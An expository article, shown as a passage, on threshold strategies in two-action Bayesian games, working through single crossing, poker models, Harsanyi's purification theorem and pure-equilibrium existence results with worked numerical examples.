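# Threshold strategies in two-action Bayesian games, and their extension to three or more actions

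## Bayesian games and why two actions can give a cutoff

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of people who each choose an action while holding private information, such as what the action would cost them or a hint about how well it will turn out. Economists use these games to study auctions, market entry, voting and bank runs. Often each player has two options, such as entering a market or staying out. In the solution, each player then tends to use a threshold strategy, which means acting if a private number lies on one side of a cutoff and holding back if it lies on the other. Having only two actions does not guarantee this, because it also depends on how the gain from acting changes with the private number and on how much a player can infer from that number about everybody else. With three or more actions the question is harder, and parts of it are still open.

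### Types, strategies and equilibrium

Until the 1960s, game theorists dealt almost entirely with players who knew the rules of their game in full, including each other's payoffs. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, studied players without this knowledge, such as two rival firms that do not know each other's costs. Firm 1's choice depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, what it believes firm 2 believes about that belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining that, before play begins, chance draws every player's private facts, called the player's "type", from one probability distribution that all the players know. Each player then sees only its own type. This turns ignorance of the rules into ignorance of how a chance move came out, which game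 theorists already knew how to handle.

*Pure Bayesian Nash Equilibria for Bayesian Games with Multidimensional Vector Types* (2025) defines a Bayesian game in the usual way, by its players, the actions available to each, the types each may have, a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions and types, and a probability distribution over the types. A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does for each type they might have. A pure strategy assigns each type one action, while a mixed strategy may assign a type a lottery over actions.

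A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which every type of every player does as well as it can given the others' strategies. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any Nash equilibrium of the lottery game yields such an equilibrium of the original game. Many later writers let the condition fail on a set of types with total probability zero. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, require every type to do its best. Their players may hold beliefs that fit no common distribution, so there is no shared measure of which types have probability zero. For cutoffs the choice of definition rarely matters, because the one type exactly at the cutoff is indifferent.

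### One lamp, two neighbours

Two neighbours share a path with a broken lamp. Each can pay to mend it, and a working lamp is worth 1 to each of them, whoever paid. One payment is enough, and a second adds no benefit. Paying would cost neighbour 1 $c_1$ and neighbour 2 $c_2$, where the costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Each neighbour knows only their own cost, and they decide at the same time.

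Take neighbour 1, and let $p_2$ be the probability that neighbour 2 pays. Paying brings $1 - c_1$ for certain. Not paying brings 1 if the other pays and 0 otherwise, so $p_2$ on average. The payoff difference, meaning the expected payoff from paying minus the expected payoff from not paying, is

$$D_1(c_1) = 1 - p_2 - c_1.$$

It falls steadily as the cost rises, and it hits zero at $c_1 = 1 - p_2$. Below that cost neighbour 1 should pay, and above it neighbour 1 should not. The same reasoning applies to neighbour 2. If both use the same cutoff $c^*$, the chance that either one pays is $c^*/2$, since costs spread evenly over an interval of length 2. The cutoff must therefore satisfy

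$$c^* = 1 - \frac{c^*}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c^* = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Each neighbour then pays with probability 1/3. A neighbour with a cost of 0.5 gets 0.5 from paying and 1/3 from waiting, and so pays. With a cost of 0.8, the neighbour gets only 0.2 from paying and still 1/3 from waiting, and so waits. At a cost of 2/3, paying and waiting give the same payoff.

Somebody living alone on the path would pay at any cost below 1. Types with costs between 2/3 and 1 hold back only because the other neighbour might pay. The lamp stays dark whenever both costs exceed 2/3, which happens with probability 4/9, even though the lamp is worth 2 to the two neighbours together and no cost is ever above 2.

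### The lemma

The lamp illustrates a general fact about games with two actions. Call the actions 0 and 1, let $t$ be a player's type, and hold the others' strategies fixed. Let the payoff difference $D(t)$ be type $t$'s expected payoff from action 1 minus its expected payoff from action 0. Suppose $D(t)$ is negative for every type below some type $t^*$ and positive for every type above it. Then every best response is a threshold strategy with cutoff $t^*$.

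Types below $t^*$ get strictly more from action 0 and types above it get strictly more from action 1, so each plays its better action with probability 1. Only type $t^*$ can play either action or randomise. If the type distribution is atomless, no single type has positive probability, so the choice at $t^*$ does not affect any other player's expected payoff. If $D$ never changes sign, the player takes the same action at every type, which is a threshold strategy with its cutoff at one end of the range.

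Economists call the condition on $D$ single crossing. It requires the payoff difference to go from negative to positive once as the type rises, but the difference may otherwise rise and fall. A stronger condition, increasing differences, requires that $D$ never fall as the type rises, and it is often easier to check. In the lamp game the payoff difference falls with cost, so the condition holds if we define the type as $t = -c$. The difference is then $t + 1 - p$, where $p$ is the chance that the other player pays, and it rises one for one with $t$. In *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, Mason and Valentinyi (2007) likewise define a firm's type as the negative of its marginal cost in a model of firms choosing output.

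If $D$ equals zero over a whole interval of types, any pattern of acting and not acting within that interval is equally good for the player. A threshold strategy is then still a best response, but not the only kind. Under Athey's (2001) condition in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, some best response is monotone, meaning that higher types never take lower actions, but others may switch to a lower action as the type rises over a range where several actions are equally good.

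With two actions, a player's best choice depends only on the sign of one function, the difference between the actions' expected payoffs. If that difference crosses zero once as the player's type increases, the best choice switches at a cutoff. With three actions, the player compares three payoffs, and knowing that one pairwise difference crosses zero once does not determine the types for which the third action is best.

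The lemma does not care whether one player's action encourages or discourages the other's. In the lamp game the actions are strategic substitutes, since paying is worth less when the other is likely to pay. A current example that can go either way is the Prisoner's Dilemma in Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*. Two players each cooperate or defect, and defecting always brings a player more money. But each player also puts a private weight $\alpha$ on the other's money, and that weight, the player's altruism, is the type. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. For a player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability $q$, the gain from cooperating works out at

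$$D(\alpha) = (4 - q)\,\alpha - (1 + q).$$

This rises with $\alpha$ for every possible $q$, so the player cooperates when altruism exceeds $(1+q)/(4-q)$. The cutoff is 1/4 for a player sure the other will defect and 2/3 for a player sure the other will cooperate, so with these numbers the actions are again substitutes. Hashidate shows that cooperation becomes a strategic complement, more attractive the more likely the other player is to cooperate, when the loss from being the lone cooperator outweighs the temptation to be the lone defector. A cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can then coexist. The best responses are cutoffs in both cases.

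### One number per player

Without the cutoff result, a strategy in the lamp game could be any division of the costs between 0 and 2 into those at which the neighbour pays and those at which the neighbour does not, and there are too many divisions to search. A threshold strategy is a single number. In equilibrium each player is indifferent at the cutoff, which gives one equation per player. For the two neighbours, with cutoffs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the equations are $x_1 = 1 - x_2/2$ and $x_2 = 1 - x_1/2$. Their only solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 2/3$, so there is no equilibrium in which the neighbours use different cutoffs. With other ranges of cost there can be many solutions. Cutoffs also make it easy to trace the effect of changes in the setting. If the lamp is worth 1.5 to each neighbour instead of 1, the equation for the common cutoff becomes $c^* = 1.5\,(1 - c^*/2)$, the cutoff rises to 6/7,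 and each neighbour pays with probability 3/7.

One can also find the solution by repeatedly taking best replies. Suppose neighbour 2 pays at any cost below 1. The best reply is a cutoff of 0.5, the best reply to that is 0.75, and the next two are 0.625 and 0.6875. Each step halves the distance to 2/3. Mason and Valentinyi's 2007 paper generalises this in a theorem that compares two rates. The first is the minimum rate at which the payoff difference rises with a player's own type, which is 1 in the lamp game. The second is the maximum rate at which the difference changes with the others' cutoffs, which is 1/2 here. If the first rate is larger, each round of best replies brings any two guesses about the cutoffs closer together, and the game has exactly one equilibrium.

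### Against every strategy, or only against monotone ones

The lemma holds the others' strategies fixed, but the payoff difference depends on those strategies. The statement that a game "has single crossing" can therefore mean two things, which are easy to confuse but support different conclusions. It can mean that the payoff difference crosses zero once whatever strategies the others use, or only that it does so whenever the others use monotone strategies.

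If single crossing holds against every strategy, every equilibrium consists of threshold strategies, because each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. If it holds only against monotone strategies, each player still has a threshold best response when the others use thresholds, so one can look for an equilibrium among threshold strategies. Athey's existence theorem takes this approach under the weaker assumption and also covers more than two actions. It does not rule out additional, non-monotone equilibria.

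The stronger property is easy to get when types are independent. In the lamp game the two neighbours' costs are independent, so $p_2$ is the same for every type of neighbour 1, whatever strategy neighbour 2 uses. Neighbour 1's payoff difference therefore varies with its type only through its own cost. It follows that the pair of cutoffs at 2/3 is the only equilibrium, even allowing mixed strategies. Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, give the same argument for a large population in which a player who acts receives its own type plus a term that depends on how many others act.

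When types are correlated, the weaker property can hold even though the stronger one fails. Consider a two-player version of that model. A player who acts gets its type $t$, plus 1 if the other acts and minus 1 if the other does not; a player who stays out gets 0. Both types are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose first that the other player acts when its type is above 0. A higher type then raises a player's expected payoff from acting, both directly and because it indicates that the other is more likely to act. The payoff difference between acting and staying out therefore rises throughout and crosses zero once, at 0. Now suppose the other player acts only when its type is below 0. A player with type −0.5 expects the other's type to be negative too, so it expects the other to act and gains by acting. A player with type 0.5 expects to act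 alone and stays out. For types far from zero, the direct effect is larger than the effect of the other's action. The payoff difference crosses zero three times, near −0.95, at 0 and near 0.95. The best response is to act between the lower two of these points and above the highest, which is not a threshold strategy.

Mason and Valentinyi's 2003 paper bounds how much correlation such a game can bear. The stronger property survives if

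$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho} > \frac{k}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the types and $k$ the width of the range within which the others' behaviour can move a player's payoff. In the game just described $k$ is 2 and $\sigma$ is 1, and the correlation has to stay below about 0.78. Their 2007 paper has a version for general payoffs with the same logic. The direct effect of a player's type on the gain from acting must outweigh the change in that player's beliefs about the others, multiplied by the most that the gain can amount to. Negative correlation is allowed so long as it is weak enough.

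With strategic substitutes, correlation can make even the weaker property fail. In the lamp example, suppose that both neighbours always have the same cost, say because they would call the same electrician. Neighbour 2 uses a threshold strategy and pays when the cost is below 2/3. At a cost of 0.5, neighbour 1 knows that neighbour 2 will pay, and so does not pay. At a cost of 0.8, neighbour 1 knows that neighbour 2 will not pay, and so pays. Neighbour 1's best response is to pay only when the cost is between 2/3 and 1. This is not a threshold strategy, because a low cost is still a reason to pay but is also evidence that neighbour 2 will pay.

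Applied work often avoids the question by considering only cutoff strategies. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) studies coordination games in which players choose whether to participate. It calls the restriction to cutoffs customary and compares the highest and lowest participation across cutoff equilibria, in which everyone with a signal above some level participates. The restriction may be harmless in a coordination game, where thresholds tend to reinforce each other. But it remains an assumption about which equilibria count unless someone has shown that the payoff difference crosses zero only once against every strategy.

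## Poker models and random payoffs, 1938 to 1985

In the examples so far, cutoffs failed only when the players' types were correlated. In poker, they can fail even when types are independent. Émile Borel analysed a simplified poker in a 1938 book on games of chance, and John von Neumann analysed a similar one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, his 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern. In both models, each of the two players has two actions and one private number. Both models predate the idea of a Bayesian game by more than twenty years.

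### Two poker games that differ in one rule

Each player puts 1 unit into the pot and receives a hand, a number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each player sees only their own hand. Player 1 either bets 2 units or does not. After a bet, player 2 can fold, which gives player 1 the pot, or call by matching the 2 units, and then the higher hand wins the pot.

The models differ in what happens when player 1 does not bet. Player 1 loses the pot in Borel's game but "checks" in von Neumann's, where the players compare hands at once and the higher hand takes the pot. In *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve both games with a simpler method than the original ones, by writing down which player must be indifferent at each boundary. They count the 2 units already in the pot as belonging to nobody, so giving up the pot is worth 0, taking it without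 a call is worth 2, winning after a call is worth 4, and losing after a call costs 2.

In Borel's game, player 2's best strategy is to call with hands above 1/2. If player 1 has a hand $x$ below 1/2, a bet is equally likely to win 2 because player 2 folds or lose 2 because player 2 calls, so it is worth 0, the same as not betting. Above 1/2, a bet is worth $6x - 3$. Player 1's payoff difference between betting and not betting therefore never falls as $x$ rises, so a threshold strategy is a best response.

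Other strategies do equally well. Equilibrium determines how often player 1 bets with hands below 1/2. Player 2 must be indifferent about calling with a hand of exactly 1/2, which requires player 1 to bet with half of the hands below it. Player 1 can do this by betting with every hand above 1/4, or by betting with every hand above 1/2 and tossing a coin for each hand below. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend the threshold at 1/4. If player 2 calls with a hand that is too weak, the bluffs most likely to profit are those with the best of the losing hands.

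### Why the worst hands bet

In von Neumann's game, weak hands are no longer all alike, because a check wins the pot whenever the other hand is lower. Suppose player 2 calls with hands above $c$, and player 1 bets with hands below $a$ or above $b$, where $a < c < b$. Each of the three boundaries gives an indifference equation.

Player 2 must be indifferent between folding and calling with the hand $c$. This hand beats every bluff, since the bluffs lie below $a$, and loses to every bet from above $b$:

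$$4a - 2(1-b) = 0.$$

Player 1 must be indifferent between betting and checking with the hand $a$. A bet wins 2 when player 2's hand is below $c$ and loses 2 otherwise, while a check wins 2 when player 2's hand is below $a$:

$$2c - 2(1-c) = 2a.$$

Player 1 must also be indifferent with the hand $b$. A bet now wins 2 against the hands that fold, wins 4 against the calling hands between $c$ and $b$, and loses 2 to the hands above $b$:

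$$2c + 4(b-c) - 2(1-b) = 2b.$$

The first equation gives $b = 1 - 2a$, the second gives $c = (1+a)/2$, and the third simplifies to $2b - c = 1$. Substituting the first two into the third gives $a = 1/9$, so $b = 7/9$ and $c = 5/9$. Player 1 bets with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9, and checks with hands in between.

Player 1's payoff difference, the value of betting minus the value of checking, shows where the second boundary comes from. Against an opponent who calls above 5/9 it is

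$$D(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{2}{9} - 2x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{5}{9}, \\[2pt] 4x - \tfrac{28}{9} & \text{if } x \ge \tfrac{5}{9}. \end{cases}$$

It falls from 2/9 at the worst possible hand to −8/9 at a hand of 5/9, then rises to 8/9 at the best possible hand. It crosses zero at hands of 1/9 and 7/9.

A hand below 5/9 never wins after a call, so a bet is worth 2/9 to player 1 with any such hand. Checking is worth $2x$, so the payoff from betting minus the payoff from checking falls as the hand improves. Above 5/9, a slightly better hand turns some called bets from a loss of 2 into a gain of 4. The value of a bet then rises three times as fast as the value of a check, so the payoff difference rises.

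In equilibrium, player 1 cannot drop the bluffs and bet only with good hands. If player 1 bets only with hands above a cutoff $b<1$, player 2's best reply is to call only with hands above $(1+2b)/3$. Against that reply, a hand just above $b$ gets $(8b-2)/3$ from betting and $2b$ from checking. Checking is better for every $b<1$, so player 1 would gain by changing strategy. With the cutoff at 7/9, player 1 loses 4/243 of a unit per hand on average to an opponent who replies well, whereas the equilibrium strategy earns 1/9. Never betting is not an equilibrium either, because the worst hand should bet if player 2 would always fold, and the best hand should bet if player 2 would sometimes call.

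Player 2 does use a threshold, but has a fairly weak incentive to do so. Given player 1's strategy, one third of all hands bet, and one third of those bets are bluffs. For any hand between 1/9 and 7/9, a call beats all the bluffs and loses to all the other bets, so it is worth exactly 0, the same as a fold. Player 2 could also call with probability 1/3 on every hand in that range in equilibrium. But player 1 would then be indifferent between betting and checking from 1/9 to 7/9, and could bluff with middling hands without lowering their expected payoff. Against the cutoff at 5/9, such bluffs do lower it. Ferguson and Ferguson show that this cutoff is player 2's only admissible optimal strategy, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well against everything player 1 might do and better against something.

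If the rules fix the bet at $B$ units instead of 2, player 1's average gain is $B/((B+1)(B+4))$. The gain is largest at $B = 2$, when the bet equals the pot and player 1 gains $1/9$ of a unit on average. Bets of 1 and 4 both give an average gain of $1/10$.

### A third action in 1949

Bellman and Blackwell extended Borel's game in 1949 by letting player 1 choose between two sizes of bet, which gives player 1 three actions. Ferguson and Ferguson report a solution in which, for bets of 1 and 2 units, player 2 calls the small bet with hands above 1/3 and the large bet with hands above 1/2. Player 1 makes the large bet with hands above 5/6 and the small bet with hands between 1/3 and 5/6. Below 1/3, player 1 is indifferent among all three actions, but must make the large bet with total probability 1/12 and the small bet with total probability 1/6.

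Ferguson and Ferguson suggest folding with the lowest hands and making the small bet with the best of the hands below 1/3. In this example, player 1 folds with hands below 1/12, bets large from 1/12 to 1/6, bets small from 1/6 to 5/6, and bets large above 5/6. Player 1 cannot put the actions in rising order, because player 2 will fold to large bets too often unless some of them are bluffs, the bluffs can only come from hands below 1/3, and player 1 strictly prefers the small bet with every hand between 1/3 and 5/6.

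Real hands are not independent, because the players draw from the same deck and a high card in one hand cannot be in the other. Ferguson and Ferguson extend both two-action solutions to some kinds of negative dependence. They leave open the case in which high hands tend to occur together.

### From hands to types

In the poker models, a hand is a number, and a higher number is better. The types in Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968 are more general, and his definition does not supply the order that a cutoff needs. The textbook *Modeling strategic behavior* (2023) describes a type as everything a player knows that is not common knowledge, including the player's beliefs. In one of its examples, player I has two types with identical payoffs. Player I assigns probability 1/3 to a certain payoff table for player II under one type, and 2/3 under the other. Neither type can be usefully ranked above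 the other until one knows how player II will act under each table.

His assumption that one distribution generates everybody's beliefs also restricts those beliefs. With two players and two types each, there are four conditional beliefs, one for each type. A joint distribution over the four pairs of types has only three free numbers, so three of the beliefs determine the fourth. In the textbook's numerical example, one type of player II assigns probability 5/7 to one of player I's types. If we raise that probability to 6/7 and keep the other three beliefs the same, no common distribution fits.

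### Replacing coin tosses with private information

Many games with complete information have equilibria only in mixed strategies, which game theorists found hard to interpret. People rarely seem to toss coins before acting, and a player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason of their own to choose them with the exact probabilities that keep the other players indifferent. In 1973 Harsanyi answered both objections with a game of private information.

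Two firms each decide whether to invest in a market. A firm that stays out gets 0. A firm that invests alone earns 1, and if both invest, each loses 1. If the rival invests with probability $p$, the expected payoff from investing is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, which is zero when $p = 1/2$. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each firm therefore invests with probability 1/2.

Now suppose that investing alone earns firm $i$ the amount $1 + \theta_i$ instead of 1. The shock $\theta_i$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two shocks are independent and each firm knows only its own. The payoff difference between investing and staying out is

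$$D(\theta_i) = (1-p)(1+\theta_i) - p,$$

which rises with $\theta_i$ as long as the rival sometimes stays out. Each firm's best response is a threshold strategy. Try the rule "invest if the shock is positive" for both. The rival then invests half the time, and the payoff difference becomes $\theta_i/2$, which is positive exactly when the shock is. The rule is a best response to itself, whatever the size of $\varepsilon$. Neither firm randomises, and almost every type strictly prefers what it does. Still, each firm sees the other as investing with probability 1/2, just as in the mixed equilibrium.

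The match is exact here only because the shocks are symmetric around zero. If the shocks are uniform between 0 and $\varepsilon$, each firm invests with probability about 0.586 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, 0.512 when it is 0.1 and 0.501 when it is 0.01. This probability approaches 1/2 as the shocks shrink.

Harsanyi's shocks do not eliminate the other equilibria. The investment game has two more, in which one firm always invests and the other never does, and both survive as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The same happens in a coordination game. Let two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. This game has two equilibria in which both players choose the same action for certain, and a mixed one in which each chooses B with probability 2/3. Add to each player's gain from choosing A an independent private shock that is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.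 For small $\varepsilon$ the cutoff equation again has three solutions, and in the middle one the players choose B with probability $(2-\varepsilon)/(3-2\varepsilon)$, which tends to 2/3. Mason and Valentinyi's uniqueness condition from the previous section therefore fails here. When the types lie in a tiny interval, a small shift in one player's cutoff changes that player's behaviour a great deal, and this outweighs the direct effect of the other player's own shock.

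### What the purification theorem covers

Harsanyi's general result has two parts, both about games in which every player's payoffs receive small independent shocks with a continuous distribution. First, whatever the original payoffs, almost every type has a single best action in any equilibrium of the disturbed game. Second, for any "regular" equilibrium of the original game, pure or mixed, and any sequence of such shocks that shrinks to zero, the disturbed games have pure equilibria whose action probabilities converge to those of the original equilibrium.

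An equilibrium is regular, roughly, if the equations that define it still have a solution nearby after a small change in the payoffs. (Formally, a certain determinant of their derivatives is not zero.) In almost all games with finitely many actions, every equilibrium is regular. One exception is a game in which a single player chooses between two actions that both pay 1, so every lottery over the two is optimal. When random shocks are added to the payoffs, the player picks the action with the larger shock, so the distribution of the shocks determines how often the player picks each action. If the distribution treats the actions alike, the player picks each one half the time, however small the shocks are. The lottery that picks the first action with probability 0.3 is therefore not the limit of the player's behavior as these shocks shrink to zero.

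Games with several stages violate the regularity condition more often, because payoffs repeat across different histories. Bhaskar gave an economic example in 1998. Each young person owns two units of a perishable good, each old person owns none, and a young person may give one unit to the current old person. People prefer one unit in each period of life to two when young. Each young person sees only whether the previous young person gave. In one mixed equilibrium, the young always give after seeing a gift and would randomise after seeing none, and everybody gives.

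Small differences in altruism cannot replace the randomising. The payoff difference between giving and keeping depends on the giver's altruism and on how the next generation will respond, but not on what the previous generation did. With altruism shocks, the young therefore use the same cutoff whether or not the previous generation gave. No one is punished for keeping, so altruism is the only remaining reason to give.

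Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extend Harsanyi's idea to general sequential games by adding independent shocks to every player's payoff at every point where the game can end. They use the shocks to restrict what a player may infer on reaching a situation that the equilibrium rules out.

### Regions in place of cutoffs

Harsanyi's theorem holds for any finite number of actions, although with three or more actions cutoffs no longer describe the strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3. In a version with random payoffs, each player also receives a small private bonus for each action, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If the opponent plays each action a third of the time, all three actions have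 an expected payoff of 0 before the bonus, so the player chooses the one with the largest bonus. By symmetry, each action has the largest bonus with probability 1/3.

A player's type now consists of three numbers, but only the differences between them matter. Let $u$ be the bonus for rock minus the bonus for scissors, and $v$ the bonus for paper minus the bonus for scissors. On a plane with $u$ and $v$ as axes, the player chooses rock where $u$ is positive and larger than $v$, paper where $v$ is positive and larger than $u$, and scissors where both are negative. These regions are three wedges that meet at the origin. If the opponent's probabilities change, the meeting point moves but the wedges keep their shape, so the two coordinates of that point determine the player's strategy. With $m$ actions there would be $m - 1$ coordinates, and with two actions the single coordinate is the cutoff.

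The payoff shocks must vary enough to break every tie between actions. If only rock carries a random bonus, a cutoff separates rock from the other two actions. The difference in expected payoff between paper and scissors then depends only on the opponent's choices, so it is the same for every type, and an equilibrium that uses both must leave every type indifferent between them. A player could still avoid randomizing by choosing paper at some bonuses below the cutoff and scissors at the others, which would make the bonus a private coin toss. In the 1980s, several theorists based existence theorems on this use of private information. Later work on types with several components again described strategies by regions of the type space.

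### Pure equilibria without an order on types

In *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, Radner and Rosenthal (1982) proved that a game with finitely many players and actions has a pure equilibrium if every player observes private information that has an atomless distribution and is independent of the other players' observations and payoffs. The information need not affect anyone's payoff. For example, a firm in the undisturbed investment game could invest whenever its manager's breakfast weighs less than the median breakfast, and its rival would face the same odds as before.

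Khan, Rath and Sun (2006), in *The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games*, set out the conditions formally. Each player $i$ observes $t_i$ and has a payoff that depends on everyone's actions and on a variable $s_i$. The variables $t_i$ and $s_i$ may be correlated in any way, but the pair must be independent of what the other players observe, and the others' observations must be independent of one another.

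Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, allowed players' types to be correlated through a common state, such as whether a market is booming or shrinking, which may also affect everyone's payoffs. Their pure equilibrium theorem requires that the state take finitely many values and that types be atomless and independent of one another given the state. Each player's payoff may depend only on the actions, the state and that player's own type.

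Khan and colleagues' version of the proof starts from a mixed equilibrium and removes the randomising one player at a time. The other players' expected payoffs depend on this player's strategy only through the probability of each action in each state. So it is enough to find a pure strategy that has the same probabilities in every state and gives each type an action its old lottery might have picked. The other players then face the same odds as before, and the player's own types still choose among actions that were already optimal for them. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz had shown in 1951 how to turn lotteries over finitely many actions into pure strategies with the same averages, when the types are atomless and there are only finitely many averages to match. Milgrom and Weber credited them with the whole step from a mixed strategy to a pure one. Khan and colleagues point out that the 1951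 papers do not show that each type's action can be one its old lottery might have picked, and they supply a proof.

Purifying a mixed strategy can produce a strategy in which only a middle band of types acts. Suppose there are two states and a player's type lies between 0 and 1. The type has density $2(1-t)$ in the bad state, where low types are more likely, and $2t$ in the good state, where high types are more likely. Suppose also that in a mixed equilibrium every type acts with probability 1/2. A pure strategy that replaces this one must also have the player act with total probability 1/2 in each state. If only types above 1/2 act, the probability is 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad one. If only types between 1/4 and 3/4 act, it is 1/2 in both states, which no threshold strategy achieves.

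When a randomized strategy is not part of an equilibrium, a pure strategy that replaces it must also match the player's own payoff, as another of Khan and colleagues' examples shows. A player's type is uniform between 0 and 1, and the player chooses each action with probability 1/2 regardless of type. Action 0 gives a payoff of 1 to types below 1/2 and 0 to the rest, and action 1 always gives 0. The average payoff is therefore 1/4. The pure strategy of choosing action 1 below 1/2 and action 0 above has the same action probabilities but a payoff of 0. Choosing action 0 below 1/4 and between 1/2 and 3/4, and action 1 otherwise, matches both the probabilities and the payoff.

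Milgrom and Weber's "distributional" strategy is a joint distribution of a player's type and action, which an outside observer could in principle record over many plays. They also proved that mixed equilibria exist under much weaker conditions. *Characterization of equilibrium existence and purification in general Bayesian games* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes the main condition as a limit on how dependent the types may be. For instance, it rules out perfect correlation when each player's type is atomless. In 2003, Simon gave an example of a game with finitely many actions that violates this condition and has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

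### Matching pennies on a triangle

Radner and Rosenthal gave a simple game to show why their theorem needs its independence condition. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Before playing, player 1 sees a number $x_1$ and player 2 sees a number $x_2$, neither of which affects the payoffs. The pair is uniform on the triangle where $0 \le x_1 \le x_2 \le 1$, so each number has an atomless distribution, but player 1's number is never above player 2's.

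If both players ignore their numbers and show heads with probability 1/2, they are in equilibrium. The game has no pure equilibrium.

In any equilibrium, almost every type must think the opponent equally likely to show heads and tails. Each player can secure 0 by tossing a coin, and their payoffs sum to zero, so both expect exactly 0. A type that thought one side more likely could win on average by choosing the better reply. If such types had positive probability, their player would expect more than 0 if they did so and all other types tossed a coin.

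If player 2 has the number $x$, player 1's number is uniform between 0 and $x$. Suppose player 1 uses a pure strategy, and let $H$ be the set of numbers at which player 1 shows heads. For player 2 to face even odds, $H$ must fill exactly half of the interval from 0 to $x$. This must hold for almost every $x$, so by subtraction $H$ must fill exactly half of every interval, however short.

No set of numbers can do that. A theorem of Lebesgue implies that any set with positive length fills almost all of some short interval, and $H$ would have length 1/2. For example, if player 1 shows heads for numbers below 1/2 and tails above, a player 2 with the number 1 faces even odds, but a player 2 with the number 0.5 knows that player 1 is showing heads.

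In the example with two states, a pure strategy had to match the lottery's probability twice. Here each of player 2's types has a different belief about player 1's number, and player 1 would have to match the probability for a continuum of these beliefs. If the two players' numbers were independent, $H$ would only have to fill half of a single interval, which is easy. By Milgrom and Weber's theorem, the game would have a pure equilibrium if a state with finitely many values accounted for the correlation on the triangle, so no such state can account for it.

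However, the players can come close. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ equal pieces, and let both players show heads on the first half of each piece and tails on the second half. For any $x$, the heads numbers between 0 and $x$ then have a total length within $1/(4n)$ of $x/2$. Types of player 2 very near 0 can still guess player 1's choice, but they are rare, and on average neither player can gain more than $2/n$ by changing strategy. In 1983 Aumann, Katznelson, Radner, Rosenthal and Weiss proved more generally that if each player, after seeing their own type, puts zero probability on every single type of the others, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there are pure strategies from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating.

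### Later extensions of the theorems

When action sets are finite, independent types are sufficient for a pure equilibrium, but one can also exist when types are correlated. Barelli and Duggan (2015), in *Purification of Bayes Nash equilibrium with correlated types and interdependent payoffs*, extended purification to a large class of finite-action games in which types are correlated, players' payoffs may depend on each other's types, and a player's available actions may depend on their own type. Work by He and colleagues also allows infinitely many actions, in which case independence is no longer sufficient. They cite a 1999 game by Khan, Rath and Sun in which two players with independent uniform types each choose a number between −1 and 1. Each player's payoff is continuous and depends only on their own type and the actions, but the game has no pure equilibrium.

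The condition that He and colleagues propose has two parts. First, the product of each player's payoff and the density that describes how the types are correlated must split into a finite sum of terms. This plays much the same role as the finite number of states in Milgrom and Weber's theorem. Second, the part of each term that depends on the player's action must use only some of the player's information. The player can then use the rest in place of a private coin toss. They prove that pure equilibria exist under this condition, and that no weaker condition would guarantee them in general.

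None of these theorems guarantees a cutoff strategy, even with two actions. Purification may produce a pure strategy that assigns an action to a band of types, as in the example with two states, or one that alternates between actions over a hundred strips, as in the approximate solution to matching pennies. Athey notes that the method in the papers of the 1980s turns a mixed equilibrium into a pure one only if types are independent, or independent given a common state, and no player's type directly affects another's payoff. Her own theorem drops both requirements, and its proof describes each monotone strategy by the types at which the action jumps.

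## Private costs: contributing, voting and entering, 1985 to 2009

The purification theorems guarantee a pure equilibrium but do not describe its form, and in von Neumann's poker a second boundary appears even though the hands are independent. Models of public goods, voting and market entry are usually easier to analyze, because a player's private information is typically a cost that only this player bears. If the costs are also independent, every best response is a threshold strategy, whatever the other players do.

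### Why a private cost gives a cutoff

Suppose that acting, instead of not acting, changes player $i$'s payoff by

$$t_i + g(a_{-i}),$$

where $t_i$ is the player's type, $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions and $g$ can be any function. The type might be the negative of a cost. Fix the others' strategies, and let the types be independent. As in the lamp game, every type of player $i$ then expects the same behaviour from the others, so the average value of $g$ is a single number, $G_i$. The payoff difference is

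$$D_i(t_i) = t_i + G_i,$$

a straight line with slope 1. It crosses zero once, at $-G_i$, so every best response is a threshold strategy. For a player with cost $c_i = -t_i$, the rule is to act when the cost is below $G_i$, the expected benefit of acting.

The argument holds for any $g$ and any strategies of the other players. The others may randomize, or act only when their costs are intermediate. Actions may be complements, substitutes, or complements up to a point and substitutes beyond it.

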